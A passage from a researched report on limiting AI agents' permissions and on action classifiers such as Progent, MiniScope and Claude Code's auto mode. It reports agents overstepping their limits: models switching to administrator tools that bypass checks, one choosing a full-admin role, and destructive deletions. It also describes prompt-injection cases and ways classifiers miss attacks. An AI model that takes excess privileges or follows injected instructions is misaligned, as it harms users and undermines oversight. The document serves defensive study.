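| `send_slack_msg` | The recipient is alice, the user's own Slack name |

One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

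The hostile email might also persuade the policy-writing model to add a rule for sending email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates could loosen its limits in this way. Progent's defence is to compare the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

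A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can be true together, makes the comparison, so a persuasive email can't affect the result. But the approver still has to judge the expansion, and can't do so by how the request arrived, because the legitimate to-do list and the attack both came by email.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which the data contains planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, though some models completed slightly fewer.

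The main tests approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% figure doesn't measure how well the approval step works. The attacks mostly failed because the policy-writing model wrote good policies. When the researchers kept the first policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them might not take long.

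The AgentDojo tests allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout, so they test limits on what an agent does more than limits on what it sees. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop such attacks because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

An agent can also start with no permissions and request them as it works. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and adding more when needed. The hard part is deciding how much to request.

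Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate this from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. The agent submits a plan that lists the API calls it intends to make, and MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best set, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 possible calls are available through more than one route. MiniScope therefore solves an integer program:

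minimise Σ cost(v) × x_v

such that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan

Here x_v is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and the weight given to each scope depends on how many different calls it permits. Suppose the shop's agent needs to read a ticket and look up an order. If "read tickets" permits 3 calls, "read orders" permits 4 and "read everything" permits 20, MiniScope chooses the first two scopes, which have a total weight of 7.

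The number of calls a scope permits is a crude measure of its danger. If one scope permits reading an order and refunding it, and another permits ten ways of reading orders, an agent that only needs to read an order would get the scope with refunds because it permits fewer calls. Zhu and colleagues let developers change how scopes are scored, and the harm bound would be a better basis for the score. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that a task can have two minimal sets, neither of which contains the other. For example, an agent could find a missing parcel through the shop's order records or through the courier's account, and somebody has to decide which access matters less.

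If the plan needs a scope the user hasn't granted, MiniScope asks whether she wants to allow it once, allow it for the session, always allow it, or refuse. In the paper's example, the user wants to reply to an email about an event, and the agent first gets read-only access to Gmail. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent's next plan includes both sending and deleting, so MiniScope requests full access, which should make the user suspicious. If she refuses, the task ends for lack of permission, and the agent neither deletes the email nor replies to it.

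Choosing "always" at a permission prompt saves the user from answering again, but these permissions accumulate. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over the life of a grant. An agent may still be authorised to make a call weeks after the task that justified the permission ended.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with synthetic requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared it with language models that chose the permissions themselves. Proprietary models found the smallest set of permissions 70–83% of the time, and open-source models 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60% depending on the type of user.

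MiniScope's evaluation measures the size of the permission set, the delay and the user's effort. It doesn't measure how many attacks succeed or how many tasks the agent completes, so it has no figure comparable to Progent's 1.0% attack success rate. MiniScope also offers no protection within a scope. An agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone, whereas a Progent rule can specify the recipient.

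### From named tools to clicks

Both teams tested their systems on tool calls, not on web pages. A call to `send_slack_msg` includes the action and the recipient, so a simple rule can check both. A click includes only screen coordinates, such as (640, 410), so the same kind of rule can't tell what the click does or whom it affects. If the click submits a refund, the agent may have typed the amount several steps earlier.

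Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't handle actions like this, and suggest that a future version could confine clicks to a region of the screen. That might keep an agent inside one application, but it would work badly inside a shop's admin site, where the same "Confirm" button may appear in the same place for a reply and a refund.

A checker could examine the request that a click sends to the website, since the request contains the amount and the recipient. But somebody would have to work out how each site structures its requests and update the rules whenever the site changed. The site's own developers are much better placed to do this. A policy for each task is a good idea for an agent in a logged-in browser, but few sites support it, and Progent's results are weak evidence about how well it would work in that setting.

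### Agents that take more than they need

If agents request their own permissions, it matters whether they request as little as possible. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which could complete it. The lower-privilege tools returned a temporary error on first use, such as a lost connection, and worked on a second attempt. The researchers counted the tasks in which a model used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while a lower-privilege one remained untried.

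Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The small model Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. When the ordinary enrolment tool returned a retry message, the model switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the course's entry checks. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data escalated in much the same way.

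Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop them from choosing more privileges than a task needed. After such training, one model's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, while another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because a request such as enrolling a student is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. Instructions to prefer lower privileges and retry before escalating reduced the rate, but less so once tools started to fail.

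Yang and colleagues had more success with training aimed at this behaviour. They first trained models on examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning. Before small adjustments, the reward was 1 for finishing with lower-privilege tools and −1 for escalating too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability.

That is a large improvement, but the trained model still took unnecessary privileges in more than a quarter of tasks. In both the training tasks and the test, a tool fails once and then works. The model may partly have learned this pattern, which does not always hold in practice because real tools sometimes stay broken.

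### People who grant too much

People also often grant agents more permissions than they need. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for approval before it runs a command, but users can write allow-rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. A Python program can delete or upload files just as a shell command can, so an interpreter rule is broader than it looks.

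It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Nearly half of active users had let the agent run almost anything in the first case, and about a quarter had in the second.

Users also approved 97% of individual permission requests. Most of these were probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve, so people may think harder about one request that covers a whole task, as MiniScope's requests do, than about a long series of small ones. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an action classifier, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of approval requests.

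An agent asked to choose permissions can also grant too many. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing. It chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account, and the classifier detected the mismatch. Claude probably chose that role for the same reason people do, which is that an administrator role never fails for lack of a permission. A shop owner who asks an agent to set up its own restricted account should log in to that account and try a few things it shouldn't be able to do.

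### The first ticket the list blocks

For the shop's agent, the owner could begin with this list:

| Action | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| Read a ticket | The ticket is open |
| Read an order | It belongs to the customer who opened the ticket |
| Send a reply | It goes to that customer |
| Issue a refund | It is for that customer's order, and the day's total stays within $500 |

Unlike the earlier account, this one can read the customer's orders, which should stop the agent from refunding the same parcel twice. The site's server has to keep the daily total because a Progent rule checks the arguments of only one call at a time.

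Then a customer writes that she has moved and asks the shop to send her order to her new address. The request is reasonable, but the agent can't edit orders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by such false denials and by the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

If the owner widened the role to include editing orders, the agent could edit every order while handling any later ticket, including the hostile ones. Suppose the shop has 40 unsent orders worth $90 each. A single bad session could send $3,600 of goods to a stranger, which raises the harm bound from $2,500 to $6,100. At the earlier rate of 2 bad sessions in 1,000, her maximum expected loss per 1,000 sessions rises from $5,000 to $12,200.

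She could instead let the agent change the address on one order, once. The most she could lose is a $90 parcel. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* similarly recommends that extra permissions last only as long as the operation that needs them. Shop software may not offer permissions this narrow. If it doesn't, she can change the address herself, which takes little longer than approving the change.

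If one ticket in 15 is an address change request and each session handles one ticket, 1,000 sessions include about 67 of these requests. At a minute each, they take her a little over an hour to handle herself. The wider role would save that hour but raise the ceiling on her expected losses by $7,200. Actual losses would probably be far below the ceiling, but handling the requests herself still looks like the better choice.

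The exception works only if she checks the request. An impostor could ask for the same change, so she should compare the sender's details with the order instead of relying on the agent's summary. If she spends an hour approving all 67 requests without checking them, she has widened the agent's role in practice.

Widening the agent's permissions makes more sense for an action that is common and nearly harmless, such as sending another copy of a receipt to the address on file. The shop may not need to give the agent any new permission to handle a change of delivery address. If customers can edit their own orders, the agent can reply with a link to the order page, where the customer logs in and makes the change. A stranger who submits the same ticket can't use the link to change the order because they can't log in to the customer's account.

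## How action classifiers decide and what they know about the account

An agent with only a few permissions can still make bad decisions, such as issuing a $400 refund that the shop's server allows but the owner wouldn't. How well an action classifier can catch such decisions depends on the information it receives.

Anthropic has described one such classifier in detail, the one used in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each action. Recent versions start interactive sessions in this mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. Claude Code mostly runs commands on a developer's computer instead of clicking through websites, but its classifier serves the same purpose as one in a browser.

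### One command through auto mode

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a developer told Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and teams usually keep copies of their branches on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode would block that command.

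Claude Code applies fixed rules first. If the user or her employer has written a rule that forbids a command, Claude Code blocks it without running the classifier. Other rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where she can review and reverse the change. Auto mode ignores her broadest allow-rules, including those that let any Python program run, because they would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier. No fixed rule applies to the branch deletion, so it goes to the classifier.

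The classifier is a separate model that first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the command. Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the command runs. If it answers yes, the model reads the same input again and reasons through the decision. It checks whether the command matches one of more than twenty block rules, whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorised the action. For example, a developer's request to "clean up old branches" is too vague to authorise deleting shared branches, which is destructive, because she may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

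Claude Code then returns the refusal to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The agent might delete the local branches or ask her what she meant. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026:

| | Filter alone | Both stages |
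|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 harmless calls, the second look cuts mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40. But it can only clear commands that the filter flagged, so it never catches a dangerous command that the filter missed, and it sometimes clears one that the filter was right to flag.

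The 17% is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which the classifier missed, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier has also changed since then. In most sessions it now scores an action's severity instead of writing an explanation, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

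### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes to the code. The agent tries to force-push, which would overwrite the history stored on the server. The classifier identifies this as destructive but treats the request as consent, although the user said nothing about overwriting history. It can also make this mistake when the user has approved a similar action before.

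Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. In Anthropic's current documentation, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, while asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Most requests fall between these two. If the shop owner writes "Sort out this complaint", she may well expect a refund, and a classifier that required the word "refund" would block a lot of ordinary customer service.

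A classifier can also misread consent when one agent delegates part of its work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the point of delegation, when the classifier can still compare the instructions with what the user said.

Auto mode performed badly in an independent test where the user's consent was unclear. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for managing software and servers in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the level of risk wasn't. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the 253 never reached the classifier, because the agent made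 the change by editing a file inside the project. Among the 160 that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

The researchers don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their figures are a poor guide to how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but they suggest that a user who writes vague requests gets much less protection than the 17% rate implies.

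### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic removes the agent's other text and all tool results from the classifier's input.

An agent trying to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it, which could mislead a classifier that read the agent's text. Tool results are also dangerous because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, so the instruction can't mislead it. It receives only the attempt to send passwords to an outside address, which the user never requested. A separate scanner checks tool results for hostile instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if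 it finds any.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's text and the tool results to the classifier's input made it worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Because of this restriction, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

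Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it usually can't find out what an account is allowed to do. A site shows an account's limits on a settings page, in a list of token scopes, or in an error message when a request fails, and the agent receives all of these as tool results. In the branch example, the agent's credential might not allow it to delete anything on the server. The agent could check this with a simple command, but the classifier would see only the command, not its output. If the agent then explained the result in its own words, Claude Code would remove that text too before the classifier saw it.

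Anthropic's documentation describes the same problem with code repositories. If the agent runs a command to check whether a repository is public, the output doesn't reach the classifier, so the user has to state the fact in a message or in her settings. Claude Code now gives the classifier a few facts automatically, such as whether the user has unsaved work that a command would discard. Those facts concern the code and where it is going, so somebody still has to tell the classifier about the account's permissions.

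A more capable classifier wouldn't remove this need. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) proves a simple result about it. Let O(w) be everything the classifier can read in situation w, and let A(w) be 1 if the action is authorised and 0 if it isn't. Suppose two situations satisfy

O(w₀) = O(w₁) but A(w₀) ≠ A(w₁)

One shop might let its agent issue refunds up to $500, while another reserves anything over $100 for the owner and records this only on a settings page. The messages and tool calls leading to a $400 refund could be identical in both shops. If a classifier receives only those messages and calls, and always gives the same answer to the same input, it must be wrong in one of the shops. A classifier that answers at random will be right half the time on average, if the two situations are equally common.

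Some models use evidence about authorisation well when they are given it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each action the same and changed only the written evidence about who had authorised it. For example, a refund might be acceptable while a delegation was active and forbidden after it was withdrawn. Two of the eight systems tested judged all 160 cases correctly. The others made mistakes, and one that screens for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. The test didn't include auto mode, and its evidence was neater than that in a real conversation, where the user may have mentioned a limit once, two hours earlier.

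### Other checkers, other views

Anthropic's browser extension, Google's Chrome and OpenAI's coding agent Codex each have a checker of this kind, and each receives different information.

| Checker | What it reviews | What it reads | How it could learn an account's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Actions that no fixed rule settles | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The user states them |
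| Claude in Chrome, when set to approve automatically | Every action | Its inputs can include the latest screenshot | They appear on the screen |
| User Alignment Critic in Chrome | Every proposed action | Metadata about the action, which it compares with the user's goal | Somebody adds them to the metadata |
| Auto-review in Codex | Requests to go beyond fixed limits | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results | They appear in a tool result, or the reviewer looks them up |

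A screenshot might show the action checker in Claude in Chrome that the agent is logged in as "Support" or that the page has no refund button, but it won't show a $500 limit that appears only on another page. The screenshot may also include the ticket the agent is answering, so whoever wrote the ticket can try to influence the checker as well as the agent. Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in its internal tests of the extension, but this figure covers all the safeguards together, not just the checker.

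Even in the automatic mode, Anthropic doesn't rely on this check alone. Claude has to ask before it changes permission settings or enters potentially sensitive information. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also prohibits financial transactions and permanent deletions in every mode, which seems to rule out refunds of any size. For work that involves money or messages in the user's name, the guide suggests that she watch closely or approve each action herself.

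Google made nearly the opposite choice with Chrome's User Alignment Critic. Parker explains that the critic receives no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't manipulate it directly. It checks only whether an action serves the user's goal. If it vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can revise the plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

The critic has so little information that it may struggle with the shop's "Confirm" buttons, unless the metadata includes what each one does. Parker doesn't list the metadata's contents or give error rates for the critic.

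Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment with fixed limits on files and network access, and Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases, the agent found a safer way to continue.

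The reviewer can read tool results and occasionally runs read-only checks of its own, so it could discover an account's permissions without being told. But it also reads hostile text and the agent's description of its work, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user hadn't approved.

In OpenAI's tests, the checker approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks that tried to steal data or run an attacker's code. That figure falls to 90.2% if the tests include destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% of overeager actions, but the two results don't show which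 checker is better because OpenAI generated its cases while Anthropic took its cases from real sessions.

Auto-review may give a browser agent less protection than these rates suggest. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists access to a new website as a trigger for review, but not each click on a site the agent can already access. If the shop's admin site is already approved, a refund there might never reach the reviewer.

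### Anthropic's August tests

Anthropic published a second set of results in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic ran or commissioned all the studies.

In the largest study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point in each session, an approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers caught six that auto mode missed. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

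This is good evidence that people stop reading when software asks for approval all day. It is weaker evidence about an owner who approves a handful of refunds, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The testers also approved all but six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so adding a tired human reviewer would have helped very little.

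Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic examples of the ones that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context about its environment, including whether a repository was public. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

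This is the August result most relevant to restricted accounts, because it suggests that a classifier makes better decisions when it knows more about the system it protects. It doesn't isolate that effect, because Anthropic added rules on handling sensitive data at the same time. The facts Anthropic describes adding also weren't about an account's permissions.

In the remaining test, an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

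These results are weaker evidence about auto mode than they seem. With no permission checks at all, the Claude models fell for only 0.09% of the attacks, so there was almost nothing for the classifier to stop. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, since GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03% of them when it ran without auto-review and with full access to the computer. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to Chrome with its own software, which left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions, so the test doesn't measure how well Claude in Chrome would protect the shop.

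### Results from outside the company

Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wanted independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In it, a software package tells the agent to download some files with a second package before running its tests. The command looks like ordinary setup work, but the second package steals the user's data. When Anthropic launched auto mode, Willison (2026) had argued in *Auto mode for Claude Code* for fixed limits on files and network access instead of protection that depends on a model.

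Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier can replace such limits. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported a working attack in August, and the company replied that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and isn't a security guarantee.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested commands whose effects are hidden in this way. The simplest example is a standard command that deletes temporary files and rebuilds the program in one project, but deletes the source code in another because a file in that project changes what the command does. A classifier that reads only the command cannot tell the two projects apart.

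On a benchmark of 102 tasks with this kind of hidden harm, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. On a broader benchmark, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. The researchers ran auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier and another as the agent, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent. These numbers aren't a fair measure of Anthropic's product, but they show how little a checker can do when a command's effect is hidden.

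Wu and colleagues also built an alternative called Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changes, and gives a model a short report of the effects so the model can decide whether to keep them. In their benchmark, each dangerous task was paired with a safe one that had the same request and command but no hidden harm. When the model could read the whole conversation but not the effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. With the report of effects, those rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. The researchers designed both Caper and the benchmark, so independent tests might show weaker results, but both conditions used the same model.

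Caper depends on being able to undo a command, so it switches off the network while the command runs. It can't undo anything that has left the computer. On the shop's website, a refund request leaves the computer as soon as the agent clicks, so a checker can't try the refund first and has to predict its effect from the information it has about the site and the account.

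## Whether a restricted account should change the classifier's verdict

Suppose the shop owner tells the classifier that the agent's account can refund at most $500 a day. The agent then proposes a click on "Confirm", which might refund one customer or start a bulk refund, and the classifier can't determine which. It should probably block the click if the agent is working in the owner's own session. Using the restricted account makes the worst outcome much cheaper, but it doesn't make the owner any more likely to have wanted the click.

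### Three positions

One position is that the classifier should judge the action alone, because a limit on damage isn't consent to it. An owner who can lose at most $500 hasn't agreed to lose it. Anthropic instructs its auto mode classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a refund cap isn't evidence of what the user asked for. Auto mode already tends to mistake vague requests for permission, and it could misread a note about a low limit the same way.

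*AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' actions, similarly calls sandboxes "necessary but orthogonal" because they constrain where an action runs, while the checker evaluates the action itself. The checker can be used on top of any sandbox.

But an action's effect depends on the account. A click that would refund every order from the owner's account can refund at most $500 from the restricted one. Anthropic also tells its classifier to evaluate "the real-world impact of an action", and a classifier that ignored the cap would judge an impact that can't occur. The argument from consent is much stronger when the owner's wishes are clear. If she has said "no refunds today", a $40 refund is wrong even though it is under the cap.

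A second position is that the less harm an account can do, the less strict the classifier should be. In *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI describes a reviewer that can approve low-risk actions automatically, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them, so riskier actions need clearer consent. On this view, "Sort out this complaint" might justify a refund in the restricted account but not in the owner's.

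But "restricted" describes the whole account, and the restriction doesn't reduce every harm equally. In the earlier example, the restricted account's harm bound was about a twentieth of the owner's, but the harm from disclosing a customer's details was the same. A classifier that became twenty times more lenient about everything would let through messages it should block.

The third position avoids this by relaxing the classifier only for harms that the restriction has been shown to limit. If someone has checked that the server enforces the refund cap, the classifier can be more lenient about refunds, but not about messages. This position takes more work, because the owner has to state each limit separately, but it follows most naturally from working out the consequences.

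### The cost of each mistake

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule for such decisions, which is to choose the option with the lower expected loss. Let u be the chance that the action is unwanted. Let C be how much worse off the owner is if the classifier blocks a wanted action than if it allows it. Let H be how much worse off she is if the classifier allows an unwanted action than if it blocks it.

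Allowing the action costs u × H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − u) × C. The classifier should therefore block when

u × H > (1 − u) × C

which rearranges to

u > C / (C + H)

The threshold can be very low. Elkan points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card transaction even if it is probably legitimate. In his example, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $5,000 one if the chance is above about 2.3%.

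For the shop, suppose a wrong block costs $5, mostly in the owner's time and the customer's patience.

| Action | H, owner's account | Threshold | H, restricted account | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A click that may start a bulk refund | $20,000 | 0.025% | $500 | 0.99% |
| A message that discloses a customer's address | $2,000 | 0.25% | $2,000 | 0.25% |
| A clearly labelled $40 refund | $40 | 11% | $40 | 11% |

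The cap raises the threshold for the ambiguous click about fortyfold. Suppose 0.2% of clicks like this are unwanted. That is above the threshold in the owner's session, so the classifier should block the click unless there is evidence in its favour, such as a request for a bulk refund. In the restricted account, the classifier should allow the click unless evidence raises the odds that it is unwanted to about five times the usual level.

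The cap shouldn't change the verdict on the message, because it doesn't limit what the agent writes. It shouldn't change the verdict on the $40 refund either, because the stated amount limits the loss to $40 in both accounts. Information about the cap helps the classifier only when the size of an action's effect is unclear or when effects accumulate.

A classifier that wrongly approves one refund because of a misleading ticket may do so again, so losses can add up. A wrong block is usually noticed quickly, because the customer complains or the agent asks the owner what to do, but wrong approvals can continue unnoticed. Five hundred $40 refunds would cost the owner $20,000 if the agent worked in her own session, whereas the restricted account's cap would block the thirteenth. The cap is therefore relevant when the classifier is deciding how to treat a whole run of similar refunds, even though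 the amount of each one is visible.

The classifier's threshold also has to reflect the limit that applies. If the "Confirm" button might send a message instead of issuing a refund, the worst outcome in the restricted account is the $2,000 disclosure, not the $500 refund, so the threshold is 0.25%. Using the 0.99% threshold based on the refund cap would make the classifier four times too lenient.

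### When the classifier can ask

A classifier may be able to ask the user instead of allowing or blocking an action itself. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) works through a similar choice at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. When an automated test of a code change fails, the cause may be a real fault or a random glitch. Treating a real fault as a glitch wastes two hours of developers' time, undoing a good change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes fifteen minutes whatever the cause.

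The best choice is to dismiss the failure when the chance of a real fault is below 12.5%, undo the change when it is above 75%, and ask in between. An error in the estimate matters only if a threshold lies between the estimate and the true chance. For example, estimating 30% when the true chance is 50% does no harm, because asking is the best choice at both values.

The refund cap likewise changes the verdict only when the classifier estimates a chance between 0.025% and 0.99% that the ambiguous click is unwanted. The classifier should block the click in both accounts if its estimate is 3%, and allow it in both if its estimate is 0.01%.

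Suppose the classifier can also prompt the owner for a decision, which costs her $1 in time. Prompting is cheaper than allowing when u × H is more than $1, so the classifier should start prompting when u reaches 0.005% in her own session and 0.2% in the restricted account. Prompting is cheaper than blocking when (1 − u) × $5 is more than $1, which means u is below 80%. That limit doesn't depend on H, so the cap changes how often the classifier interrupts her but not what it blocks outright.

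This assumes she reads the question and answers it correctly. The paid testers in Anthropic's August study mostly approved the dangerous command, so a classifier shouldn't treat a quick "yes" as conclusive.

### Keeping the costs out of the estimate

If the classifier is a language model, the owner could write the cap into its instructions. The model should then raise its threshold for uncertain refunds but leave its estimate of u unchanged, because the cap reduces the cost of an unwanted refund but not its probability. Some evidence suggests that language models don't keep cost and probability separate.

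In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), Kudum, Corbett and colleagues gave four AI code reviewers 400 matched pairs of prompts. Each prompt contained a patch (a proposed change to a program) and asked how likely the patch was to fail its tests and whether to accept or reject it. Both prompts in a pair contained the same patch and evidence. In one, both kinds of error were equally bad. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, which lowers the chance of failure that justifies rejection from 50% to about 9.1%.

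The estimates should have stayed the same, but they moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points. Some of that was ordinary variation between runs, but the change clearly exceeded it for three of the four reviewers. In a separate controlled comparison, three reviewers reported a *lower* chance of failure, on average, after reading that failures were more expensive. One reviewer often gave the threshold from the instructions as its estimate.

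With the high cost in the prompt, every reviewer's decisions were also worse than rejecting all patches. Kudum and colleagues then used ordinary code to apply the same ten-to-one rule to the estimates from the equal-cost prompts. Losses fell for all four reviewers, although the rule accepted at most 2.25% of the patches.

The study changed the costs and the printed threshold together, so it doesn't show which of them affected the estimates. It was also about code review, and a note about a refund cap might affect a classifier differently. Still, a shift of 15 points is much larger than thresholds of 0.025% and 0.99%. Half the patches in the benchmark failed, so the estimates started much higher than they would for a shop where trouble is rare. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability to a different base rate, but it doesn't add any evidence missing from the original estimate.

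In a safer design, the model would estimate whether the owner wants the action and identify what it might do, such as issue a refund or send a message, without being given the account's limits. Ordinary software would store the limits, look up H for that kind of action and apply the threshold. The dollar figures would still be rough, but changing the cap couldn't alter the model's estimate of whether the owner wants the action.

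### What published rules allow

Anthropic configures auto mode with written rules instead of dollar figures, and some of these rules already let a restriction affect the verdict. A user can describe her systems to the classifier in "environment" entries, which are written in ordinary sentences. Unless the user describes containment, the classifier assumes, as a fail-safe default, that Claude Code runs on an ordinary machine with open internet access. A user who runs it in an isolated container can say so in the entry on host containment, list the hosts it can reach, and name the identity it uses for the task. Until she names that identity, the classifier blocks requests for the machine's own credentials.

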